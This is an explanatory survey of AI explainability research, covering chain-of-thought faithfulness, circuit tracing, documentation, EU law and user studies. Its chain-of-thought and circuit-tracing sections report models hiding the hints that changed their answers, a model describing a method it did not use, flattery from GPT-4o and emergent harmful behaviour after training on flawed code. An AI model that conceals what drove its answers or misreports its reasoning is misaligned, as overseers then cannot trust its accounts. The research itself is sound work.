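In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, ran this test on two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so more detail did not mean the account was more complete. In another experiment, training made models rely on hints more often, but the models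 mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 questions on academic subjects. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer. With the five kinds of written hint, the models switched to the hinted option in 10,276 runs. According to a language model used as a judge, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these runs. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and had little to do with model size.

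Young also measured acknowledgement with a second method, which searched for keywords and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three language models.

| Hint | Single judge | Keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor favours this option | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contain this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
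| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The methods' results differ most for the professor's opinion. A keyword search counts any mention of that opinion, while the single judge had to decide whether the reasoning depended on it. If a model notes that the professor favours B and then argues for B on other grounds, it passes the keyword search but may fail with the judge. The mention would still help a person reading the reasoning to notice a possible influence.

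DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice its score in Anthropic's. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the judge used a broader definition and that the model may have changed. The two studies therefore do not show that reasoning models have become more faithful since 2025. An acknowledgement rate can change a great deal with the model, the hints or the grading method.

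By a rough keyword count, mentions of the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning texts but in only 28.6% of their final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, they appeared in 93% of the reasoning texts and in none of the answers. An applicant who received only the answer would miss most of the mentions that an auditor could find in the reasoning.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning that doesn't mention the hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. The hint may have drawn the model's attention to an option, and the stated arguments may also have contributed to the answer. This is a fair objection to calling the reasoning fabricated, but it is less useful to someone checking a decision, because the reasoning still omits the factor that changed the result.

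Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) asked models separately whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. The models sometimes argued for "yes" to both questions, or "no" to both. Each argument looked coherent by itself, so someone who asked only one of the questions would have had no reason to be suspicious.

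### Changing a step in the reasoning

Another way to test reasoning is to alter its text and see whether the answer changes. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025) distinguishes this from planting a cue. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took questions that a model had answered correctly in several steps. They changed one step, for example by replacing a 2 with a 7 or inserting a false claim, deleted everything after it and made the model continue from there.

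With Google's Gemma 2 9B, the change led to wrong answers in 3.9% of cases on school maths, 22.3% on general knowledge and 40.9% on hard reasoning problems. The maths problems had altered numbers and the others had false claims, so the rates are not quite comparable. But when Jia and Mu altered numbers in difficult arithmetic problems, the error rate rose to 64.5%.

The model usually reached the right answer on easy problems whatever the altered step contained, but on hard problems its answer depended much more on the written steps. Difficulty is relative to the model, so more of a stronger model's written steps might have no effect on its answer.

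The experiment tested only small models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters. A right answer also does not necessarily mean that the model ignored the altered step, since it may have noticed the mistake and corrected it. Jia and Mu used a language model to sort the results, and found that the split between ignored and corrected mistakes depended heavily on the instructions they gave it.

Even when some steps matter, a reader may be unable to tell which ones. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured each step's importance by having the model continue from that point 50 times and counting how often it reached its original answer. In one geometry problem, a step that raised the possibility of an error in the setup had no effect. A later step that raised the possibility of an error in the coordinates of point A uncovered a wrong sign and increased the chance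 of reaching the final answer from about 52% to 94%.

The two steps read almost alike. Language models picked out the important steps better than a simple baseline did, but fell well short of what the data allowed. Training a model to find these steps helped much more when the reasoning ended in a wrong answer than when it ended in a right one. Du and colleagues also found that harder problems more often contained at least one important step, which agrees with Jia and Mu's result.

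### Tasks that need written reasoning

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argues that written reasoning should be most informative when a model cannot do the task without it. The hints in Anthropic's study were so simple that a model could use them without writing anything down. For *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR gave three models maths problems too hard for them, along with clues to the answers. Some clues stated the answer, while others took work to decipher. One clue gave the answer as the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4,002.

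METR first measured whether each model could decipher a clue without writing out any reasoning. It then examined 21,272 runs with clues that the model needed written reasoning to decipher. Only three were plausible cases of the model neither showing its steps nor mentioning the clue.

This result depends on a relaxed definition of faithfulness. In one of METR's illustrations, the clue is "7 + 8 * 2", and the model writes that it dreamt of multiplying 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. METR counts this as faithful because the calculation is visible, even though the model gives a false source for the numbers. The experiment is good evidence that difficult steps appear in the text, but weaker evidence that the text reveals where the information came from.

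The models also did not use many of the clues until METR wrote an unusual prompt to make them do so, and that prompt may have led them to mention the clues more often than they otherwise would.

Incomplete reasoning could still be useful. METR had another model read the reasoning without seeing the clue and decide whether the first model had used one. It detected 99.3% of the runs with a clue and correctly ruled out clue use in 96.2% of those without. Solving an otherwise impossible problem with a clue probably looks different from attempting it without one, so clue use would be easier to detect here than a slight influence on an ordinary judgement.

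If a model has to combine ten years of accounts to decide on a loan, an inspector can probably find the calculation in its reasoning. METR's argument gives little reason to expect a prejudice about the applicant's district to appear there, because the prejudice requires no calculation.

### Circuit tracing

Circuit tracing follows the computation inside the model. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the method, and Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, apply it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. It has five main steps:

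1. The researchers train a replacement for part of the network. The replacement uses features, units that are more likely than ordinary ones to respond to something recognisable, such as Texas or numbers ending in 6. For Haiku, the researchers used 30 million features, of which only a few hundred are active on a typical token.
2. They correct the replacement for one particular prompt. Wherever its results differ from the model's, they add the difference as an "error node", which has an effect but no explanation. They also copy the model's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between tokens.
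3. They draw an attribution graph of how the active features influenced each other and one token of the answer. The influence of one feature on another is the activity of the first multiplied by the weight of the connection between them.
4. They remove the parts with little influence, give the remaining features labels based on the texts that activate them, and group similar ones.
5. They return to the original model, suppress or strengthen some of the features, and check whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

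The last step is necessary because the replacement is a kind of surrogate and can produce the right output by a different route.

Lindsey and colleagues demonstrated the method with the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completed with "Austin". The graph contained a path from Dallas to Texas, another from Texas and the idea of a capital to Austin, and a shortcut from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin could not explain this, so the model must have used the intermediate step. *ADAG* (2026) reports that other researchers found a very similar route in another model, Llama 3.1 8B.

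The method can also show what a medical suggestion is based on. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) discusses a prompt in which Haiku had to suggest what to ask next of a woman who is 30 weeks pregnant and has severe abdominal pain, a mild headache and nausea. Haiku's graph linked her symptoms to preeclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy, and then to other signs of it. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the leading suggestion changed to asking about decreased appetite, which would fit the model's alternative diagnosis, a disorder of the bile system.

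### How Claude added 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for 36 + 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got this, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, then adding the tens.

The attribution graph instead showed two paths. One estimated the size of the sum by adding "something near 36" to "something near 60", which gave about 92. The other dealt only with the last digits, using the memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The model combined the two results to get 95.

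Ameisen and colleagues tested this by suppressing the features for the final 6. The model then answered 98. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit became 8, as if the model had added 9 to 9. This result fits the graph well. But when they suppressed the features for the final 9, the model answered 91. Adding 6 to 6 would have given a number ending in 2, so the graph does not fully explain the model's answers.

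Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and separately learned its own way of adding. A person checking the explanation would find a correct method and a correct answer, but could not tell from them that the model had used a different method.

Haiku gave this explanation after its answer, so the example does not by itself show that reasoning written beforehand is unfaithful. That is shown by another example, in which the model received a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4 and wrote a derivation that ended in 4. As Barez and colleagues retell it, the graph showed that the model had worked backwards from the hint and chosen an intermediate value of 0.8 because it would lead to 4. *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps* reports that the model described using a calculator when it got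 the same problem without the hint, although the graph indicated that it had guessed.

### How much an attribution graph captures

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are successes, and even these capture only a small part of what the model does.

Ameisen and colleagues provide more exact measurements from a small 18-layer test model. Without corrections, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original in about half of cases, on a hard test that excluded tokens the model found easy to predict. In one representative graph, features and the words of the prompt provided 80% of the input to the parts that mattered, and error nodes provided the rest. Only 61% of the influence on the answer could be traced from the prompt without passing through an error node. Removing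 nine-tenths of a graph's nodes to make it simple enough for a person to read typically reduces the share explained by about a fifth.

The original method also doesn't show why the model attends to one token rather than another. When Haiku had to choose the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed that it answered "B" because it had internally marked B as the correct option, but not how it knew that 1945 was correct. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) has since extended the graphs to cover attention.

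Inspecting an answer this way also takes a lot of work. Each graph explains a single token, and the models in Young's study typically generated about 800 to 3,800 tokens of reasoning per question. Inspecting one answer completely could therefore require thousands of graphs, each with dozens or hundreds of parts to interpret. *ADAG* describes a system that groups and labels the features automatically, which should save time, but somebody then has to check the labels.

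Outsiders can use the method only on models whose weights they have. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software for drawing graphs of popular open-weight models. An applicant refused by a bank could not use it on the bank's private model, although an auditor with access might.

### Networks trained to be sparse

Researchers use circuit tracing to try to understand a tangled network after training. In its 2025 work on sparse circuits, OpenAI tried to prevent the tangle by forcing almost all of a network's weights to be zero during training, so that each unit connected to only a few others.

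Researchers trained small language models on computer code and gave them simple tasks. In one, the model had to close quoted text with the same kind of mark, single or double, that had opened it. They found a small circuit that detected the opening mark, recorded which kind it was and copied this to the end of the text. The model could still do the task when they deleted everything outside the circuit, but it failed when they deleted the circuit's few connections.

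This is stronger evidence than an attribution graph provides, because the circuit consists of the model's own connections and passes tests of both sufficiency and necessity. However, sparse networks need far more computing power than ordinary ones to reach the same ability, and the ones OpenAI studied were much smaller and less capable than commercial models. For more complicated tasks, such as tracking a variable's type in a program, the researchers could only partly explain the circuits.

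## Tracing a decision back to its data and design choices

Even a complete map of a model's circuits would not show why its developers built it that way. Anyone can read the bank's loan formula, but it doesn't explain the bank's choices either. Suppose that before setting the numbers in the formula, the bank deleted the records of 2,000 old loans because they did not say how long the borrowers had been in their jobs. Most of these borrowers were self-employed and had repaid. A self-employed applicant could recalculate her score, and an auditor could confirm it, without either learning that the bank had discarded the records most like hers.

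The formula also doesn't show who decided it should predict defaults, or whether the bank tested and rejected a milder penalty for missed payments. These questions concern provenance, the record of where a system's data and design choices came from and how they were handled.

### Documentation as explanation

Selbst and Barocas recommend records for judging whether a model's rules are justified. These would show the developers' goals and constraints, how those shaped the model, and how the organisation uses its output.

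A model trained to predict profit could rank applicants differently from one trained to predict default, since a borrower who often pays late may pay a lot in fees. A lender that wants to reach overlooked applicants might still predict default but collect other kinds of data about them. Selbst and Barocas note that traditional credit scorers tend not to pay for such data, and that lenders are unsure which new kinds regulators will allow. Developers also decide how to treat unusual cases, which records to set aside for testing and how much to adjust the model.

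Some of the limits come from competition. Lenders used to work with borrowers throughout a loan to make sure they repaid, and banks first adopted credit scores to save this cost. A lender that went back to the old method would probably have to charge more interest and might lose its customers. This competitive pressure helps explain why lenders refuse a risky applicant instead of offering a loan with support, but no part of the model records the pressure.

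The same score can also lead to different decisions. In an example from Selbst and Barocas, one lender automatically rejects anyone whose predicted chance of default is above 50%, while a credit union sends everyone between 40% and 60% to a loan officer. An applicant at 55% would therefore be rejected by the lender but could still get a loan from the credit union. An organisation may also use a model for something its developers did not intend. COMPAS was designed to identify people who would need more social services after prison, but American courts now commonly use it to decide whom to detain before trial.

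Selbst and Barocas describe two ways for outsiders to see records of these choices. A company could keep them private until a lawsuit or an audit requires it to hand them over. Or the law could require an algorithmic impact statement, modelled on the environmental impact statements that American agencies have written since 1970. The developers would publish a draft, take comments and publish a final version. They would have to explain which options they rejected and why, and describe the likely effects of each option, including doing nothing. An applicant could then learn that the bank had considered keeping the 2,000 loans. A lawsuit might reveal the same thing, but only after someone had suspected a problem and paid for a lawyer.

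### Kroll's argument that no system is wholly inscrutable

In *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, Kroll (2018) argues that no computer system is wholly inscrutable, because someone chose its purpose and judged it good enough to use, and others can ask for that person's reasons. They can ask who set the requirements, which alternatives the developers considered and why they rejected them, and how the developers know that the system meets its requirements. Kroll describes this as understanding a system intensionally, through its design. People can also understand it extensionally, by measuring its inputs, outputs and effects.

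Kroll's discussion of COMPAS considers both data and design choices. ProPublica found that COMPAS wrongly rated black arrestees as high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. The gap followed mathematically from a difference in arrest rates and the designers' requirement that a given score mean the same risk for everyone. Someone reading the model's weights could easily miss that design choice.

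Kroll argues that systems usually seem opaque because their owners have the power not to answer questions about them. Kroll concedes that some developers apply a learning method to data without deciding what the result should capture, which makes the result hard to understand. But Kroll calls this malpractice by whoever controls the system, and says inspectors can still learn about such a system through experiments and new data.

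The European Commission takes nearly the opposite view, writing on its AI Act page that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a decision. Two incidents from 2025 help show how far each view is right.

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o and found that the model had begun to flatter users and agree with them too readily. The company withdrew the update within days and published an account of what had happened. Its tests and a trial with users had looked good, and it had released the update even though some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. The company thought that a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had contributed to the problem. This supports Kroll, because records of the design and the release decision explained a good deal without anyone tracing the model's computation.

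The other case is harder for Kroll. Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 programming examples whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. The model then also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. The researchers had chosen the purpose and the examples themselves, so they had nearly perfect records of this stage, but the result surprised them and the records did not explain it. A comparison helped a little, because the effect disappeared when the users in the examples asked for flawed code for a legitimate reason, such as a security class. OpenAI researchers later linked much of the behaviour to particular features inside the model.

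Kroll could count these experiments as the kind of investigation the paper recommends, but they came after the behaviour and explain a general tendency better than any single answer. Kroll's claim is therefore convincing about the decision to build and use a system, but much weaker about a single output. A system with a well-documented purpose can also still be inscrutable in Selbst and Barocas's sense, because it may follow rules that nobody can trace.

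Language models raise a further difficulty because their makers intend them for almost any task. OpenAI's reasons for releasing a model would not show whether it is fit to assess loans. A bank that uses the model for loans has judged for itself that the model is fit, and an inspector should ask to see the tests behind that judgement.

### Datasheets, model cards and decision logs

Researchers have proposed standard forms for some of these records. *Datasheets for Datasets*, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues first published in 2018, proposes a list of questions for people who create a dataset. The questions cover why they made it, how they collected and labelled the data, what is missing, and whether they kept the raw data after cleaning. Honest answers to the last two would have exposed the deleted loans. In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card, a short document that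 describes a model's intended uses, the data behind it and its test results, with separate results for different groups of people.

Developers choose what to write in these forms. In a 2024 study, Weixin Liang and colleagues analysed about 32,000 model cards on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Developers filled in the training section most consistently, and the sections on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact least often. An inspector looking for known weaknesses would therefore often find the limitations section empty.

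A decision log covers a single case. For a loan, it could contain the applicant's details and their sources, the version of the model, the score, the threshold and the name of any officer who changed the result. Kroll adds that developers can make any system reproducible, even one that uses random numbers, so that an inspector can rerun a decision and get the same answer. In Kroll's view, failing to do this when it matters is another form of malpractice.

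A log doesn't prove that the bank has kept the right model, but the bank could publish a digital fingerprint of the model file before using the model. The fingerprint is a short code that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the file. An auditor who later received the file could check it against the fingerprint, then rerun the decision. Kroll and colleagues had earlier described cryptographic methods that let an organisation prove it applied a rule fixed in advance without revealing the rule. Such a proof would have met one of the Vienna expert's concerns, that a company might describe one formula and use another.

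The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, sorts the information into process-based explanations, about how an organisation designed and ran its system, and outcome-based explanations, about a particular decision. It applies this division to six types of explanation. Four of them would cover most of what a refused loan applicant might ask:

| | Process | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale | How the bank made sure it could explain the model's results | Why it refused her, in everyday language |
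| Responsibility | Who answers for each stage, including outside suppliers | How to get a person to review the refusal |
| Data | Where the old loans came from, who chose them and what the bank removed | Which of her details the bank used, and from what source |
| Fairness | What the bank did about bias in the data and design | Whether it treated her like similar applicants |

The remaining types concern safety and performance, and the system's impact on people. Separating process-based from outcome-based explanations is useful because an organisation can be open about one and silent about the other. However, the ICO describes process-based explanations as a way of demonstrating good governance, which encourages an organisation to list what it did well. Selbst and Barocas's impact statement would require more, because the organisation would also have to include the options it rejected.

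### Estimating which past cases affected a score

Documentation describes a dataset as a whole. Training-data attribution tries to identify which examples in it affected a particular output.

Suppose a simple model predicts an applicant's risk as the share of defaults among the ten past borrowers most like her. Four of them defaulted, so her risk is 0.40, and the bank refuses anyone above 0.35. An auditor suspects that one of the four defaults is a clerical mistake. Without that record, her risk would have been 3/9, or about 0.33, and the bank would have accepted her.

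With a neural network, the auditor would have to retrain the model without the record to get this answer. Testing each of a million old loans this way would take a million training runs. Influence functions, an older statistical technique that Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied to modern machine learning in 2017, estimate the effect without retraining:

change in score ≈ (1/n) × ∇f(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

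Here n is the number of past loans, z is the loan to be removed and x is the applicant. The terms ∇L(z) and ∇f(x) measure how the model's error on the old loan and the applicant's score, respectively, change with each parameter. H describes how sharply the average error rises as the parameters move away from their trained values. An old loan has a large influence if it shifted the parameters in a direction that strongly affects the applicant's score.

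In the example with ten borrowers, the average is the only parameter. If the model measures error as half the squared difference, the formula gives a change of (0.4 − 1)/10 = −0.06. The estimated risk without the disputed record is therefore 0.34, close to the true 0.33.

The formula works well for models like this one, where training has a single best solution and removing one record changes little. Neural networks usually don't meet these conditions, and in 2020 Samyadeep Basu and colleagues found that the estimates were often poor for deep networks. Juhan Bae and colleagues argued in 2022 that much of the discrepancy arises because the formula approximates the effect of adjusting the finished network to fit the old loan less closely, while keeping its other behaviour nearly the same, rather than the effect of training a new network without the loan.

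In 2023 Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic scaled the technique up to language models with as many as 52 billion parameters, but they had to simplify the calculation and search only part of the training text. Andrew Ilyas and Logan Engstrom wrote in 2025 that existing estimates for large networks often correlated only weakly with the true effects. Their own method, MAGIC, came much closer in tests. It has to work back through the whole training run for each output it explains, so a bank that discarded the details of its training run could not use it.

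Even a perfect estimate of one record's influence can mislead. If a mistake appears in two copies of a record, removing just one may barely change the result, even though the two together decided it. High influence also doesn't show that a record is wrong. For now, influence estimates are most useful for giving an auditor a shortlist of old loans to check by hand. The applicant could rarely check them herself, because the records are about other people.

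### What EU data protection law lets an applicant see

The Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerns the woman in Vienna whose phone operator refused her a contract. Her case shows how long a person may have to wait for an explanation. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the scoring company to give her meaningful information about its reasoning. The company went to court, claiming that its method was a trade secret. In October 2019 the court found that the company had broken the law, and this decision became final. But the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, concluded that the company had already done enough, although the company had provided nothing new. The woman challenged this conclusion, and in 2022 a second Austrian court asked the Court of Justice what the company had to disclose.

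The Court answered in February 2025, more than five years after the first court decision. It held that the main purpose of the right to an explanation is to let people express their view and contest the decision, which they cannot do properly without understanding the reasons for it. The company must therefore describe its procedure so that the woman can understand which of her data it used and how.

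The Court of Justice also ruled out an Austrian provision that normally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret. A company can no longer deny access just by claiming a trade secret, because an authority or a court has to weigh the company's interests against the applicant's in each case.

The right is strongest on the outcome side of the ICO's table. It covers how a person's data is used to reach a result, and it would be hard to argue that it also entitles them to know which old loans a bank deleted or which models it rejected. Even the other people's scores that the Vienna expert asked for may be protected data, so the woman might never see them herself.

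### The AI Act's duties and when they apply

The AI Act covers more of the process. Articles 12 and 13, in the text passed in 2024, deal with logs and transparency, and Article 86 deals with explanations to the people affected. As of December 2026, the dates for a credit-scoring system are as follows:

| Article | Duty | Who gets the information | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system must be able to record events automatically | Mainly the maker, the bank and regulators | 2 December 2027 |
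| 13 | The maker must provide instructions that let the bank interpret and use the output | The bank | 2 December 2027 |
| 86 | The bank must explain the system's role and the main elements of its decision | The applicant | 2 August 2026, but with little apparent effect yet |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the application of Articles 12 and 13 from August 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the articles apply from 2 August 2028. The European Parliament's research service reported in October 2026 that only the standard on quality management had appeared and that the rest were still in development.

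Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires logs that help people identify risks and monitor the system. It lists minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Logs for those systems must include the times of use, the database, the data that produced a match and the people who verified it. Article 12 has no such list for credit scoring, so a bank's system might comply without recording everything needed to rerun a decision to refuse credit.

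Article 13 requires the instructions to include the system's accuracy, its known risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups and information about the training data. This information would help a loan officer decide how far to rely on a score. The article does not give the applicant a right to the instructions.

Article 86 is the only one of the three that gives her a right of her own. It covers significant decisions that she believes have harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights, but only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. It could be most useful when a loan officer makes the decision with the help of a score, because the right in data protection law is aimed at automated decisions.

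The 2026 regulation did not change Article 86, so the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 appears to govern it. But the article applies only to high-risk systems, and the section that defines them does not apply to credit scoring until December 2027. The Act also exempts high-risk systems already in use before that date unless their design changes significantly afterwards. This exemption would seem to cover every credit model in use today, so a bank could keep using one for years without having to comply, as long as it did not significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

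Until then, a refused applicant has to rely mainly on data protection law. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that producing a score can be an automated decision if another company relies heavily on it. An applicant may therefore have a right to an explanation from the agency even if a loan officer at the bank signed the refusal. The applicant's claim to an explanation would be much weaker if the officer gave the score little weight.

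## Whether people find errors when they inspect a decision

An applicant who has every record of a bank's decision might still overlook a mistake in it. Only experiments can show how often people find errors this way. Researchers started by asking users what they wanted, and for a long time they ran very few experiments.

### What doctors wanted and what persuaded auditors

After developing MYCIN, Edward Shortliffe wanted to know what would make doctors accept advice from a computer. *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes* (Teach and Shortliffe, 1981) surveyed 146 physicians. Eighty-five had signed up for a course on medical computing at Stanford, and the other 61 were Stanford faculty or local doctors who had not.

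The doctors rated 15 possible requirements for an advisory program from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important). The ability to explain its decisions came first, with an average of 1.42. Never making an incorrect diagnosis came 14th, with −0.45. Teach and Shortliffe concluded that doctors would reject a program that gave dogmatic advice, even if the advice was accurate.

The doctors could have cared about accuracy and still given perfection a low rating, since they would hardly expect a human consultant never to be wrong. The survey is good evidence that they wanted explanations, but it did not test whether they could use one to spot a bad diagnosis.

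Ye and Johnson (1995), in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, tested whether explanations changed people's minds about an expert system's conclusions. They showed 20 practising auditors the conclusions of a simulated system, with three types of explanation that grew out of the work on MYCIN: trace, justification and strategy. The auditors found the conclusions more acceptable when they were explained, and justifications had the greatest effect.

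This supports Clancey's view that people want to know why a rule is sound. But Ye and Johnson measured acceptance, which can rise for bad conclusions as well as good ones. They expected their results to apply in other fields where, as in auditing, nobody can easily check whether a judgement is correct. In those fields a persuasive explanation of a wrong conclusion could do the most harm, because people have little else to judge it by.

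Dhaliwal and Benbasat argued in 1996 that researchers had no theoretical basis for assuming, as they had since MYCIN, that every advisory program needed explanations. In *The Use and Effects of Knowledge-based System Explanations*, they proposed studying separately whether people use explanations, what they learn from them, how they perceive the system and how well they decide.

Gregor and Benbasat (1999), in *Explanations from intelligent systems*, reviewed the experiments up to then, most of them on knowledge-based systems such as MYCIN. People consulted explanations when something looked odd, when they wanted to learn, or when they needed a particular piece of knowledge to continue. They did not use them if getting them took too much effort, which fits the trouble people later had finding the explanations in Tutor3. Gregor and Benbasat also found that well-designed explanations could improve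 people's performance.

Gregor and Benbasat's finding that people consult explanations when something looks odd suggests that users may miss errors that make a decision look reasonable. Suppose a stranger's debt has ended up in a loan applicant's file, and the application is refused. If the refusal looks strange to the loan officer, he may open the explanation and find the debt. But the debt makes the refusal look reasonable, so he may have no reason to check. Gregor and Benbasat recommended displaying explanations automatically where this would not get in the way.

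### How often researchers tested their explanations

In *A Systematic Review and Taxonomy of Explanations in Decision Support*, Nunes and Jannach (2020) examined how well researchers had supported their claims about explanations. They searched four databases in August 2016 and selected 217 of the 1,209 papers they found. Of these, 190 proposed a technique for generating explanations or described a tool that provided them. The most common purpose was transparency about how the system works.

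Only 40 of the 190 papers included any evaluation of the explanations beyond a toy example. The share rose over time:

| Period | Techniques and tools | With an evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| 1980s | 32 | 0 |
| 1990s | 62 | 8 |
| 2000s | 40 | 12 |
| 2010 to August 2016 | 56 | 20 |

Some of the 40 evaluations did not involve users, including three that measured only how fast the program ran. Half of the user studies had 54 participants or fewer.

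Nunes and Jannach also found that none of the user studies had tested whether explanations helped people tell the system it was wrong or identify defects in it. For more than 30 years, the claim that explanations let users find errors, though possibly true, rested mainly on arguments and demonstrations, such as Davis deleting a rule from MYCIN and then finding that it was missing. Their count of user studies leaves out evaluations published separately from the original proposal, but the review also looked at 22 papers devoted to evaluation and found no test of error-finding there either.

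The available results were mixed. One study compared the same three types of explanation as Ye and Johnson and found that traces, rather than justifications, helped people most in making good decisions. The two results are compatible because the explanation that best persuades people need not be the one that best informs them. In another study, explanations helped people when the system's recommendations included the correct answer, but not when they omitted it. If that result is typical, explanations help least when the system is wrong.

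### Pricing flats with a visible formula

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether seeing a model's calculation helps people correct it. They ran four experiments, with 3,800 people in total, who estimated the prices of New York flats with the help of a model. Everyone in an experiment saw the same flats, details and predictions. The researchers varied whether the model used two details or eight, and whether its formula was visible or hidden.

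The model with two details was about as simple as the imaginary bank's loan formula. It added $1,000 for every square foot and $350,000 for every bathroom to a fixed amount. It explained most of the variation in prices but did not use the number of bedrooms. It would therefore value a one-bedroom flat with three bathrooms at $700,000 more than a flat of the same size with one bathroom, although few buyers would pay that much for two spare bathrooms. The researchers put such a flat at the end of the test to see who would correct the price.

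The first experiment had 1,250 participants, one group of whom had no model. The others guessed what the model would predict for each flat, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate. Those who saw the short formula guessed the model's predictions best, but on ordinary flats they followed the model no more closely than people whose model used a longer, hidden formula. They would have done better by following the model, because it was more accurate than they were.

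Seeing the formula made people worse at correcting its mistake on the flat with three bathrooms. Their estimates stayed closer to the inflated price than those of people who could not see the formula.

The next three experiments tested possible reasons:

- With 750 new people and prices a tenth as high, the results were nearly the same, so the high prices of New York flats were not to blame.
- With 1,000 people who priced every flat by themselves before they met the model, a visible formula no longer made the corrections worse. It did not make them better either.
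- With 800 people, half of whom saw a warning about the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, the disadvantage of a visible formula appeared only among those who got no warning.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the formula gave people too much to take in, so people paid less attention to the flat. Another explanation they considered for the first two experiments is that people who could guess the model's prediction accurately had already committed themselves to a high figure before giving their own. But the disadvantage remained in the fourth experiment, which left out the guessing, so overload is the more likely cause.

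The participants were members of the public recruited online, and their task was to price flats, not to audit a model. The researchers, by contrast, noticed how much the formula added for a bathroom and used this to design flats that it would get wrong. They point out that this would have been much harder with a hidden model. A visible formula can therefore help an auditor who has time to look for weaknesses, but distract a loan officer with a queue of applications.

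### Experiments on wrong advice since 2024

In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 370 results from 106 experiments in which people made decisions with AI. People with AI did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Explanations from the AI made no significant difference on average. They may still help in some situations, which later work has tried to identify.

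*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) suggests that an explanation improves decisions only if it contains useful information that the person lacks. The paper reanalyses two earlier studies. In one, people had to recognise deceptive text, which most people are bad at, and all three kinds of explanation improved their accuracy. In the other, people judged whether a text was positive or negative. They could already do this well, so the explanations gave them little new information and their accuracy hardly changed. The paper recommends first testing people without explanations to find out what information they lack.

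Accuracy can rise because people accept more good advice, reject more bad advice, or both. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) separates these effects by recording people's answers after they saw the AI system's prediction and again after they saw the explanation. When the prediction was wrong, the share of correct answers was 33.67% both before and after the explanation. When the prediction was right, the share fell slightly, from 64.81% to 62.04%.

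This study is close to a direct test of whether explanations expose wrong advice, and it found no benefit. However, the 95% confidence interval for how much the effect of explanations depended on whether the AI system was right runs from an odds ratio of 0.37 to 1.86, where 1 means no difference, so the study could have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

Persuasive explanations appear to make people worse at finding errors. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) tested explanations written by language models. Among 80 people who saw only the AI system's predictions, 24 (30%) were more accurate than the system. The share was similar among people who got neutral explanations and lower among those who got explanations designed to persuade. To be more accurate than the system, a person has to overrule it when it is wrong, so persuasion may have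 discouraged people from doing so. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence.

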